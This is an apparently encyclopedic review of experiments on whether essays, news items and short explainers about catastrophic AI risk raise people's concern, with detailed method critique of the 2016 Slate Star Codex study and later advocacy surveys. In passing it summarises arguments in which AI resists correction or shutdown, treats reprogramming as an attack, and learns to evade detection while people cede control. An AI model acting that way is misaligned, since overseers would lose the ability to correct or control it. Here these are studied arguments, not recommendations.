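# Whether Reading Arguments About AI Risk Changes People's Concern: The Experimental Evidence

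## What these experiments measure

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or a disaster of similar scale. Most people who come across the idea do so through essays, news stories, videos or similar material. Since 2016, researchers, bloggers and campaign groups have run experiments on whether such material changes how worried people are. The first, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, tested essays on the blog's readers. Usually, some people get the text, others do not, and everyone answers questions about AI. This procedure is simple, but interpreting a difference between the groups' answers is hard.

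### The argument in the texts

The texts differ in style but make much the same core argument. One full version is *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. It begins by claiming that AI progress will not stop at the human level, because transistors already switch millions of times faster than neurons fire and developers can add more chips when they want more computing power. It then argues that an AI able to finish long and difficult projects would have to pursue its goals stubbornly and work around obstacles, much as a chess program does. Because developers train such systems instead of designing them part by part, they cannot reliably choose the systems' goals. If those goals are wrong, people who try to correct the system or switch it off would be obstacles, and a system far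 more capable than people could probably get past them. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act soon and forcefully.

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that some specialists consider extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, each premise has a substantial probability, and the conclusion depends on how much badly motivated AI there is and how far it outstrips everyone else. Experimenters therefore have no known correct level of concern to compare readers' answers with. If concern rises after people read an essay, the experiment shows that the essay was persuasive,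 but not whether it made their views more accurate.

### Why chance decides who reads what

These experiments randomly assign who reads an essay on AI risk. If people could choose, those already anxious about AI would be more likely to pick the essay, so their high scores afterwards couldn't be attributed to reading it. With random assignment and enough people, the groups end up with about the same mix of prior attitudes and occupations. The difference between their scores is then the effect of the text plus some random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains.

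The control group does not read the AI essay. Its members may read nothing or a placebo text, such as an essay of the same length about lighthouses. The placebo is the better comparison when the AI essay is long, because both groups then spend, say, twenty minutes reading and are equally tired when they answer the questions.

Suppose everyone rates their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10, once before reading (the pre-test) and once after (the post-test). The average rises from 5.0 to 5.6 among people who read the AI essay, and from 5.0 to 5.2 in the control group, who read about lighthouses. Something other than the AI essay raised the control group's concern. The first question may have set people thinking about AI, or there may have been an alarming story in the news that day. The same thing presumably raised concern among the AI essay's readers too, so the essay's effect is their rise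 of 0.6 minus the control group's 0.2, or 0.4 points.

A before-and-after study has no control group, so in this example it would report 0.6. How misleading that figure is depends partly on the time between the two measurements. Over several years, opinion can change without any experiment. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity and 61% were by 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45% and 44%). Over ten minutes, news affects answers much less than hearing the same question twice does.

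### Averages and margins of error

The 0.4 is an average effect, and different patterns of change among readers could produce it. One reader in ten might have become four points more concerned while the others did not change, or half might have become more concerned and a third less concerned.

The measured effect is also an estimate from a limited number of people, and a different random assignment would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. The interval's width depends on how many people took part and how much their answers vary. Variation is usually measured by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average. Suppose it is 2.5 points, with 500 people in each group. If the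 researcher compares only the answers after reading, the margin is 1.96 × 2.5 × √(2/500), or about 0.31, so an estimated effect of 0.40 points has an interval from 0.09 to 0.71. The essay very likely had some effect, but it may have been very small. With 100 people per group, the interval would run from −0.29 to 1.09, which is compatible with no effect or even a small drop in concern.

Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation to compare studies that used different scales. The essay's effect was 0.4/2.5, or 0.16 standard deviations.

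### Asking the same question twice

A pre-test makes the estimate much more precise, because the researcher can subtract the differences that existed between people before they read anything. If first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, the interval in the example shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.60 with the same 1,000 people. But a pre-test also gives participants a first answer to stick to. Someone who answered 5 before reading the essay may answer 5 again to avoid looking fickle, or may use the earlier number as a starting point. This anchoring would make the essay's effect look smaller than it is.

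Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reran six political science experiments with 13,163 American adults and randomly assigned who would answer each question twice. Asking twice shrank the measured effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). At that rate, an essay that truly raises concern by 0.5 points would appear to raise it by 0.4. Asking twice also cut the standard errors, which set the width of a confidence interval, by about half, and the researchers judged this gain in precision worth the smaller measured effects in most cases. None of the six experiments was about AI; their topics included foreign aid and genetically modified crops.

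*Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* reports contrary evidence from two survey experiments. Effects were larger when questions were repeated, apparently because being asked again lets people revise their answers. Jordan and colleagues ran six experiments in each of three samples, so their result deserves more weight. A pre-test probably hides part of an effect more often than it inflates one. Many researchers avoid the problem by dropping the pre-test and comparing the groups only afterwards. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, describe this post-only design as still the default in political science.

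When the same person reads two texts in turn, the first can affect how they respond to the second, which is called carryover. For example, someone who has just read that AI may kill everyone may be less worried by an article about job losses than they would otherwise have been. Experimenters usually have half the participants read the texts in the opposite order and then average the two rounds, but Liu and Zhang prove that this gives the right answer only if the average carryover is the same in both orders. Otherwise the estimate is off by half the difference, so a difference of 0.2 points produces an error of 0.1. The first round alone is still a sound experiment, because nobody has read another text yet.

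Asking people whether the essay changed their minds is unreliable because they are poor judges of it. In Jordan and colleagues' study, half of the participants whose answers changed said their view had stayed about the same, and another 11% reported a change in the opposite direction.

### Answers that please the researcher

After reading a 2,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, participants who are asked "How concerned are you about AI risk?" can guess which answer the researcher wants. If they raise their rating from 5 to 6 out of politeness, the change is called a demand effect. Comparing them with a control group doesn't remove this effect, because people who read an unrelated essay get no such hint.

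Economists and political scientists have tested for demand effects and mostly found small ones. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants believed about the researcher's aims in 11 standard tasks, and estimated bounds on the resulting distortion that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. *Demand effects in survey experiments*, which draws on five experimental designs and more than 12,000 participants, argues that online surveys are fairly robust to demand effects. In a review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

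A demand effect of 0.13 standard deviations is modest and matters little in experiments with large effects, but it matters more when the treatment is a single essay. In the invented example, it equals about 0.3 points, which could account for most of the 0.4-point effect. The risk is greatest when the author of the text also asks the questions, or when the participants know and like the author.

### Who comes back, and what lasts

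To learn whether an effect lasts, researchers question the same people again weeks later. Persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains. If the essay's readers average 5.4 a month later and the control group still averages 5.2, the effect has gone from 0.4 to 0.2, and persistence is one half. This share is less certain than it looks because it divides one uncertain number by another. Here the immediate effect could be anywhere between 0.09 and 0.71, so the true persistence could be far from one half.

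Attrition is the loss of participants who don't return for the second survey. If 1,000 readers average 5.6 straight after the essay, the 400 who found it silly might average 5.0 and the other 600 might average 6.0. If only the 600 return and they give the same answers again, the group's average appears to rise from 5.6 to 6.0 although nobody has changed their mind. The comparison between groups may still be valid if the control group loses its sceptics at the same rate. Differential attrition is more serious, because the essay drives away a certain kind of person and the lighthouse text does not, which leaves the two groups no longer alike. A careful study compares the original answers of those who returned with those of the dropouts.

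### Five different outcomes

"The essay changed people's views on AI risk" can mean at least five things. Concern is how worried a person feels, usually on a numbered scale. Stated probability is the percentage chance of catastrophe that a person gives, which people in the field call p(doom). Ranking is where AI comes among other dangers. Support for regulation is a view about what governments should do, and action is something the person does, such as signing a petition or writing to a legislator. Here is one imaginary reader, before and after an essay:

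| Outcome | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | How worried are you about AI risk, from 1 to 10? | 4 | 7 |
| Stated probability | What is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century? | 5% | 5% |
| Ranking | Where does AI come among these ten dangers? | 6th | 6th |
| Support for regulation | Should AI companies have to meet safety standards? | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
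| Action | Will you write to your representative now? | No | No |

An essay can make a reader much more concerned about AI without changing her other answers. Suppose she already thought the chance of extinction was about one in twenty, and the essay made her feel how bad that risk is. She might still worry more about war, climate change and three other things. If she already wanted safety standards, the essay could not win her support for them, and she might not have the half hour it takes to write a letter. The essay would look very effective in a study that measured only concern, but ineffective in one that counted letters. Another reader might cut his estimate from 30% to 15% because he found the essay's reasoning weak, and still sign a petition because he thinks 15% is far too high.

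Polls of the public show the same unevenness. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, but that they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Support for independent safety standards was 86%. That leaves little room for a text to raise support, so a null result on regulation may mean only that most participants already agreed.

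A single outcome measure can combine two judgments. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) first asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. They then realised that the answers might mix how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in their next experiment they asked about likelihood and impact separately.

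### The price of asking many questions

Measuring several outcomes is sensible, but it raises the risk of a false positive. Researchers usually test a result by its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the text had no effect. By convention, they call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so a text with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a significant result on any one question. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes over their three experiments. In 19 independent tests of a text with no effect, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%.

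Adjusted p-values correct for the number of tests a study runs. The simplest method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so 0.03 in a set of ten becomes 0.30; other methods are less severe. In one of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk seemed to make people rate AI's immediate harms as more likely (p = 0.03). After adjustment, the p-value was 0.37, and when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement on a larger sample, the effect was absent (p = 0.59 before adjustment). They had also preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they put them on record before collecting the data. Preregistration stops researchers from measuring many outcomes and then presenting the one that showed an effect as the one they had set out to study.

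## The 2016 experiment on Slate Star Codex readers

In September 2016 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, was drafting a persuasive essay about AI risk. Before promoting it, he wanted to know whether any of the many existing essays was better, and whether such essays change minds at all. On 22 September, in *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), he asked his readers to read one essay each and answer some questions. He especially wanted people who knew nothing about AI risk or thought the idea was stupid. Participants could stop reading whenever they got bored, because holding a reader's attention is part of what makes an essay persuasive.

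The first questionnaire had 3,627 respondents. Four weeks later, on 20 October, Alexander asked them to answer again without reading anything (*AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, 2016). His results, published on 24 October, provide the only estimate of how much of an AI-risk essay's effect remains after a month.

### Four essays and a placebo

One essay was *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), from Tim Urban's illustrated blog Wait But Why. It uses historical analogies to argue that AI progress may accelerate much faster than people expect. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, summarizes the essay and explains that the acceleration comes from self-improvement. Suppose programmers give an AI with the intellect of a "village idiot" the goal of making itself smarter. Once it reaches Einstein's level, it can make bigger improvements, which make the next ones bigger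 still. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, had recommended the essay to laypeople on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on powerful new technologies. Alexander's list names only the first of the essay's two parts, "The Road to Superintelligence". The second is called "Our Immortality or Extinction", so his participants probably read more about the speed of progress than about its dangers.

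Alexander's own essay, *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), which he tested in draft, answers a series of sceptical questions. He first argues that AI might pass human ability quickly. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like animals to chimpanzees but only about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, and the step from an average human to Einstein needed no evolution. An AI as clever as a chimpanzee might therefore be close to overtaking everyone. Humans control lions through intelligence alone, and a superintelligent AI could have a similar advantage over humans. Locking it in a cave wouldn't solve the problem, because people would still want to use a cancer cure it offered them and couldn't be sure what else the cure would do. Alexander then argues that an AI with a simple goal is likely to go wrong unless it also understands what humans value. Simple rules of conduct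 are easy to get around, and an AI may treat an attempt to reprogram it as an attack. An AI that believed in human morality might be safe, but nobody knows how to program that morality.

Lyle Cantor's *Russell, Bostrom, And The Risk Of AI* was about a fifth as long as the others, by Cantor's estimate, and more academic in style. It cited prominent people who were worried about AI, then argued one claim at a time, answering the most common objection to each. Its central claim was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI can be extremely intelligent and still have a goal that seems stupid to us. The standard example is an AI built to make paperclips that ends up turning the whole world into them. Cantor expected readers to object that such an intelligent machine would realise that paperclips are a poor use of the world, and asked them why they thought so.

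Michael Cohen's *Extinction Risk From Artificial Intelligence* was blunter. As commenters on Slate Star Codex described it, the essay began by presenting rapid self-improvement and human extinction as the default outcome. It then explained in detail how a superintelligent AI could bring this about, with jokes and pictures for a non-technical audience. Cohen's website also had pages answering objections, such as the claim that an AI would become moral as it became intelligent, but participants saw only the main page.

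The placebo was the physicist Sean Carroll's *Maybe We Do Not Live In A Simulation*, which disputes the argument that our universe is probably a computer simulation.

### How Alexander divided his readers

The last digit of a participant's birth date determined which essay they were assigned. Those with 0 or 1 got Wait But Why, 2 or 3 Alexander's FAQ, 4 or 5 Cantor, 6 or 7 Cohen, and 8 or 9 Carroll. The digit has nothing to do with what people think about AI, so this method works almost as well as random assignment if people follow the instructions. But someone who found the assigned essay dull could open a different one and answer questions about that.

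The comments were probably a bigger problem. The announcement attracted 440 comments, many of them long arguments about AI risk, and the placebo group could read them too. One participant reported that the assigned essay made little impression but a short story recommended in the comments made a big one. If placebo readers picked up arguments for AI risk this way, the gap between them and the other groups would shrink, and the essays would look less effective than they were.

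Alexander hosted all five texts on his own site and removed anything that identified the authors. Afterwards, 67% of readers had no idea who had written their essay, 23% had a vague guess, and about 10% were fairly sure. Seventy percent finished their essay, and another 22% got at least halfway.

Only about half of the participants took a pre-test, because Alexander worried that people would anchor on their first answers. He seems to have divided them by surname. His announcement directed people with names from A to M to one version of the survey and the rest to another, and a participant from the second half of the alphabet remembered answering the same questions before and after reading. Alexander reported in his results post that the pre-test had made no real difference, and he combined the two halves. But comparing the halves could have revealed only a large distortion. Jordan and colleagues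 found that asking twice shrinks effects by about a fifth, which here would be 0.1 points. If the answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as in the earlier invented example, the measured effects in the two halves could easily differ by 0.4 points by chance.

### Concern rose by half a point

Alexander's main outcome, chosen in advance, was the answer to "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" on a scale from 1 to 10. Average concern rose by about 0.5 points. After the reading, all five groups averaged between 5 and 6. Readers of the AI essays were significantly more concerned than placebo readers, and their concern did not differ significantly among the four essays.

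The essays could still have differed in persuasiveness. Each group had about 725 people, so with a standard deviation of 2.5, two groups' averages would have to differ by about 0.26 points for the difference to be statistically significant. One essay could have raised concern by 0.5 points and another by 0.3 without the difference being significant.

Still, the texts varied so much in length and style that some commenters doubted the arguments had mattered. One suggested that just reading an essay about AI risk makes the subject more prominent in people's minds. The respectable result for Cantor's short essay fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that all four essays make the same core argument and a short version is enough. A group that read a neutral article about AI risk would have helped separate the two explanations.

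### How much of the rise came from the essays

Alexander concluded that reading a long essay on AI risk changes people's opinion by about half a point. But he seems to have calculated that figure from all participants, including the one-fifth who read a placebo text about simulations. His post doesn't give separate figures for the AI risk and placebo groups.

Unless the placebo made people less concerned, the essays themselves raised concern by roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The upper figure assumes that placebo readers' concern didn't change. The other four fifths of readers must then have risen by 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6 points, for the overall average rise to be 0.5. If placebo readers instead rose by 0.2 points, the others rose by about 0.58, and the essays' effect was only 0.38. The lower figure comes from Alexander's finding of a significant difference from the placebo, which required a gap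 of at least about 0.2 points.

A commenter called PedroS went through the published data and calculated how many people each text had persuaded:

| Text | Anti-persuaded | No change | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait But Why | 7.2% | 29.3% | 63.5% |
| Alexander's FAQ | 4.5% | 32.1% | 63.4% |
| Cantor | 4.5% | 33.6% | 61.9% |
| Cohen | 4.3% | 31.4% | 64.3% |
| Carroll (placebo) | 5.5% | 44.1% | 50.4% |

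By this count, an essay unrelated to AI risk persuaded half of its readers, and the AI essays persuaded only 13 percentage points more. PedroS did not explain which answers the tally included. It probably included more than the question about concern, because if this many people had moved by at least one point on that question, the overall rise should have been slightly more than 0.5. Even so, placebo readers were about nine times as likely to move up as down, so something other than the essays was raising people's answers. This makes the lower half of the range more likely.

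The placebo essay may also have changed readers' concern. One reader took Carroll's essay for a serious entry and came away thinking that humans might be unable to simulate human-level intelligence. Another, who was already sceptical, wondered at first whether the case for AI risk must be weak if this was one of the best arguments for it. Reactions like these would lower the placebo group's concern and make the AI essays seem more persuasive by comparison. Another commenter wanted a group that read nothing and answered the questions twice, which would have shown how much the placebo mattered.

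### The essay that readers hated

Participants' strong opinions about the essays had little to do with how well the essays performed. PedroS remembered the Wait But Why essay as the most widely loathed in the original comments, and one critic complained that its graph of "human progress" against time had no units on either axis. The essay still persuaded about as many people as the others did. It also had the largest share of readers who moved in the opposite direction, at 7.2%. If half of its readers took the pre-test, that is about 26 people, compared with 16 for Alexander's FAQ, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

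Cantor's essay got most of the criticism after the results came out. One participant called it long and wordy, although it was by far the shortest of the essays. Another stopped reading at the paperclip passage, where Cantor attributed to readers an objection the participant had never held. Cantor agreed that this was rude but said it might work well on readers who did hold the objection.

Alexander eventually recommended Wait But Why. His own essay had produced fewer increases of three points or more, Cantor's had lost some of its effect over the following month, and some people had found Cohen's repulsive. He admitted that he might be overinterpreting noise, which is probably true because the results were so close.

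### Readers who wanted to please

Participants could tell what the experiment was for even with the authors' names removed, because Alexander began the announcement by explaining that he was trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk. They were also people who liked his blog enough to read it. One commenter suggested that some of them had raised their answers out of politeness, and asked whether someone "less beloved" would get the same result.

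Alexander replied that many participants hadn't recognised the placebo, since he kept getting comments from people who didn't see what their essay had to do with AI risk. He also said he had withheld the pre-test from half the participants, partly so that they wouldn't know what number to raise. The commenter answered that a person who feels pressure to agree can give a higher number without having given an earlier one, so comparing people with and without a pre-test would not reveal that pressure.

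Several participants described their thinking as they answered. One had felt obliged to report at least some increase in concern after reading, for fear of seeming impossible to persuade. Another had realised that the simulation essay was the placebo and repeated their earlier answers as best they could remember them. Together these reactions would create a gap between the groups even if nobody had changed their mind.

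A demand effect as large as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's average bound would be roughly 0.3 points here, enough to explain half of the largest plausible effect and all of the smallest. The best evidence against this explanation is that the essay groups still scored higher a month later, when few people could have remembered their earlier answers. But even then, participants knew what Alexander was testing, and some remembered which essay they had read.

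### Which claims readers doubted

The questionnaire also asked about individual steps in the argument for AI risk. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("very unlikely") to 10 ("very likely"), and these are the averages before and after reading:

| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Humans invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
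| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 1 year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

All the increases were statistically significant, but as with concern, Alexander did not say how much placebo readers' answers had changed.

Alexander treated each answer as a judgment about one step toward catastrophe. If every step is necessary, a person who doubts any one of them has reason not to worry. Participants most doubted that human-level AI would arrive this century and that it would become superintelligent within a year. They were much readier to accept that AI would eventually become superintelligent and that humans would lose a conflict with it. Alexander found this encouraging because the argument doesn't strictly need either of the doubted claims. An AI that arrives in 2120 and takes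 twenty years to become superintelligent could still be dangerous.

Cantor thought the orthogonality thesis was the main obstacle to persuading people. That was probably wrong for this audience, since the average answer on hostility was already 6.4 before anybody read an essay, well above the answers on timing. Some readers did reject the thesis, though. One asked why an AI clever enough to manipulate people would lack common sense. Alexander replied that it could easily say what common sense recommended, but would have no reason to act on it if it were programmed with different goals. The reader still disagreed, arguing that evolution gave humans intelligence so that they would reproduce, yet many choose not to have children, so an AI that could rewrite itself might abandon its goals too.

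The ratings aren't probabilities, so multiplying their averages together doesn't give a chance of catastrophe. Only the ends of the scale were labelled, and one commenter complained that a 1 might mean one chance in seven or one in ten thousand. On the questions this commenter checked, 15% to 20% of people had chosen 1 or 10. Another commenter had no idea what being "3" concerned meant, and generally liked the numbers 3 and 7.

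The short versions of some questions also leave out part of what was asked. The full question about hostility, as quoted by a reader of Alexander's follow-up post, included AI that was only "in conflict with human interests" and assumed "no particular efforts to avert this". People who expected researchers to make such efforts could give a high answer and still not worry. This may explain why four participants gave the highest possible answer on human-level AI, hostility and defeat but rated their concern at 1 or 2.

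### An audience that already knew the debate

About 2% of participants had never heard of the debate over AI risk, 38% (about 1,000 people) were a little familiar with it, and 60% knew it at least fairly well. Alexander had hoped to reach newcomers, but his experiment mostly measured the effect of rereading the arguments on people who already knew them.

Concern rose by 0.8 points among the 38% of participants with only a little familiarity with AI risk, and by 0.5 among all participants, so it must have risen by only about 0.3 among the other 62%. Alexander thought 0.8 was not very different from the overall average, given the smaller sample. But with groups this large and a standard deviation of 2.5, the half-point difference between the two groups is probably more than chance. Concern also had more room to rise in the less familiar group, because people who knew less about AI risk tended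 to start out less concerned (a correlation of 0.47). A later study of a talk at Harvard is also relevant to whether newcomers are easier to persuade.

The experiment doesn't show that the same essays would raise concern by half a point among the general public. People new to the arguments might respond more strongly. But the Slate Star Codex readers chose to take part, enjoyed long essays and presumably liked to think of themselves as open to argument. Most people would not finish a text about superintelligence as long as Cohen's essay, which one participant measured at 19 pages. The experiment also didn't ask about regulation or give participants a way to act on their concern. One commenter suggested that future versions offer them a chance to donate money, which would show whether higher concern leads to action.

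### After a month

By the follow-up, average concern had dropped by about 0.2 points, leaving about 0.3 points of the original 0.5-point increase. Alexander described this as two-thirds of the effect. Because the figures are rounded, the share that remained could be anywhere from 44% to 73%.

It is also uncertain how the placebo group's concern changed. Suppose placebo readers rose by 0.2 points on the first day. The essays' effect would have lasted in full if those readers then fell back to where they started, but only a third of it would have lasted if they stayed 0.2 points up. Both cases are compatible with an overall rise of 0.5 and a later fall of 0.2. Alexander reported that all the essay groups were still significantly above the placebo group, which makes the lower figure unlikely. At least part of the difference lasted a month, but "two-thirds" is a rough guess.

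Of the 3,627 people who answered the first questionnaire, 2,347 answered the second. A commenter wondered whether the others had found AI risk too unpleasant to think about again, and whether their absence could explain the whole effect. Alexander pointed out that it could not, because concern had risen within the first questionnaire, before anybody dropped out. Losing a third of the sample does make it harder to tell how much of the rise lasted. If everyone who dropped out had returned to their original level of concern, the remaining rise across the full sample would be about 0.2 points, or 40% of the original rise.

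Many of the people who didn't return may not have seen the request. Only four days passed between the follow-up post and the results, and one participant who visited the blog irregularly found the survey too late. Those who did return were probably the blog's more devoted readers. The follow-up was also open to anyone. Alexander asked people who had missed the first survey not to take it, but he couldn't enforce this. The form had no option for birth dates ending in 8, one of the two placebo digits, until a reader noticed and Alexander fixed it.

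Cantor's readers lost more of their added concern than the other groups did. Alexander put this down to noise, but one commenter noticed in his chart that Cantor's group was now further from the other essay groups than from the placebo group. The groups were of similar size, so the larger difference should have been the more significant one, yet Alexander called it noise and treated the smaller one as real. He had some justification, because he had always planned to compare the essays with the placebo, whereas a group that stands out only after the results are in deserves extra suspicion. But with about 470 people left in each group, Cantor's group would have needed a lead of about 0.3 points over the placebo group for the difference to be significant. Since it was even further below the other three essay groups, they would then have been more than 0.6 points above the placebo group after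 a month, which is more than the essays probably achieved on the first day. Most likely, Cantor's readers no longer differed clearly from the placebo group, who had read about simulations.

Alexander told commenters that he hoped to run another follow-up after a year, when people might have forgotten which essay they had read. Two participants replied that they would still remember. He does not appear to have published such a survey. He put the data from both questionnaires online, but the only reanalysis seems to be PedroS's tally in the comments.

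## News articles, videos, short explainers and chatbots

The readers in the Slate Star Codex experiment liked long essays, and their concern rose by about half a point. Most people who encounter the idea of catastrophic AI risk do so in a news story or a video. Campaigners have tested such material on paid survey participants. Their figures look much larger than those from the Slate Star Codex experiment, but their designs are weaker, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

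### Ten news items, fifty people each

In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis ran ten online surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of human extinction threats. Each survey had 50 American or Dutch participants from Prolific, a website that pays adults to answer questionnaires. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) explains that participants answered some questions, read or watched one item, and answered the questions again. Three items were videos: one about Elon Musk's warnings, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears. The other seven were articles, three of them from Dutch newspapers.

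Georgiadis asked participants to list the events most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, before and after they read an article or watched a video. Between 26% and 64% of them added AI to their list or moved it up afterwards, depending on which article or video they saw. The average was 40%. She also asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction in that time, and their average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

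There was no control group, and the list question is especially easy to influence. Only about 7% of the American participants named AI before seeing anything. Someone who has just read an article about AI wiping out humanity will easily think of AI when asked to list possible causes of extinction. An article about supervolcanoes would presumably lead many people to list supervolcanoes. Reminding people of a topic is less likely to change the probability they state, but participants could easily guess that the researchers hoped for a higher number.

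The items probably differed in their effect. With 50 people per survey, a share of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and ten equally effective items would typically spread over about 20 points, but the actual spread was 38. However, Otto describes ten separate surveys rather than random assignment among them, so the groups may have differed before they saw anything. The CNN video did especially well, which one reader of Otto's summary attributed to Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that most of the video was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable results.

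Videos raised stated probability by 4.8 points more than articles did (p < 0.01). However, all three videos were in English, while three of the seven articles were in Dutch. Some of the gap could reflect differences between American and Dutch participants, or between sources such as Elon Musk and a newspaper columnist. A fair test of video would present the same script to some participants as a video and to others as text.

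Women's answers rose 4.3 points more than men's (p < 0.01), and the answers of people with a bachelor's degree rose 3.0 points more than everyone else's (p < 0.05). Georgiadis looked at age, sex, education, country and field of work, and measured two outcomes. With that many comparisons, the result for education may well be due to chance. The result for sex is stronger, but it could mean either that women were more persuaded or that they were more willing to give the answer that seemed to be expected.

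Peter Wildeford, commenting on the summary, warned against generalising from Prolific without reweighting the sample, because its users are unusually liberal and educated. He said 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Georgiadis did not measure how long the changes lasted.

### A second round, in April 2023

Four months later the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again 50 for each. By then ChatGPT had made AI a regular news subject, and an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. This time the researchers also asked about concern, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives average changes, most of them approximate:

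| Item | Added AI to list or moved it up | Stated probability (points) | Concern (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | +8 | +1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell | 48% | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus | 48% | +9 | +1.3 |
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | +11 | +1.3 |
| Time, Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | not stated | +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News article | 30% | +4 | +0.9 |
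| Fox News video | 30% | +8 | +0.7 |

The ranking depends on the measure. Yudkowsky's article, which argues for shutting AI development down, raised stated probability the most but had only an average effect on concern. The Fox News video raised stated probability about twice as much as the Fox News article did but raised concern slightly less, so this round offers little evidence that video generally works better than text.

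An average can also rise because a few people change their answers a lot. If six of the CNN item's 50 viewers had moved from 5% to 80% and nobody else had moved, the average would have risen by 9 points. Something like this may have happened, because the CNN item had one of the smallest rises in the median (the middle answer when all answers are ranked).

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade better. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. But Fox News was the only outlet with low trust, and its video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI rather than arguing that AI could kill everyone. The Observatory also found that longer articles tended to have larger effects, with exceptions. A Washington Post article from the first round had a much smaller effect than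 a Salon article of about the same length.

Support for regulation also rose. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, the share of participants who wanted AI laboratories to pause for six months went from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories did not went from 22% to 35%. Support for a laboratory pause was highest afterward, at 54%, among people who had seen the CNN and CNBC items. Both items argued for that pause, so participants may have been repeating a recommendation they had heard minutes before.

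When asked whether 300 people were enough to draw conclusions from, the Observatory correctly replied that a small sample should be plenty when a figure jumps from 5% to 50%. But a larger sample would not have made up for the lack of a control group.

The Existential Risk Observatory has also kept asking the list question of Americans who have not seen any material. The share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12%, 15%, 24% and then 34% in the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026). The Observatory calls its method rough and does not consider the 34% very meaningful in itself, since some participants don't take the questions seriously. But if the trend is even roughly right, many people who saw the same news items today would already connect AI with existential risk, and the 2022 results may no longer apply.

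### Four explainers that take three minutes

In 2025 Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, reported a pilot study of four short texts. Wilson believes that only a mass movement can make advanced AI safe, and wanted to know which arguments would help to build one. Each of 100 Americans read one text, chosen at random:

- The first reported that many experts are worried, with survey figures and the names of people who had signed the open letter for a pause.
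- The second explained that AI systems take their goals literally, like the genie in the lamp, and that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.
- The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without being able to tell honest applicants from schemers.
- The fourth told a story in which companies keep training away visible misbehaviour, AI systems learn to avoid getting caught, and people gradually hand over control.

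Participants took three minutes on average, including the time to answer the questions. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that public opinion is "highly tractable", meaning easy to influence.

Wilson got the 79% figure by asking people whether the reading had affected their concern, and did not measure their concern before or after it. Jordan and colleagues found that people are poor judges of their own changes of mind. Respondents can also tell from the question which change the researcher has in mind, and saying "no change" to someone who has just explained why humanity may die out can feel rude or obtuse. A person who was already very worried could not report that, except perhaps by ticking "much more concerned".

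The answer options were also skewed toward increased concern. There were five: less concerned, no change, and slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Wilson scored them from −1 to 3. Someone answering at random would report increased concern 60% of the time and score 1.0 on average. The actual average was 1.50.

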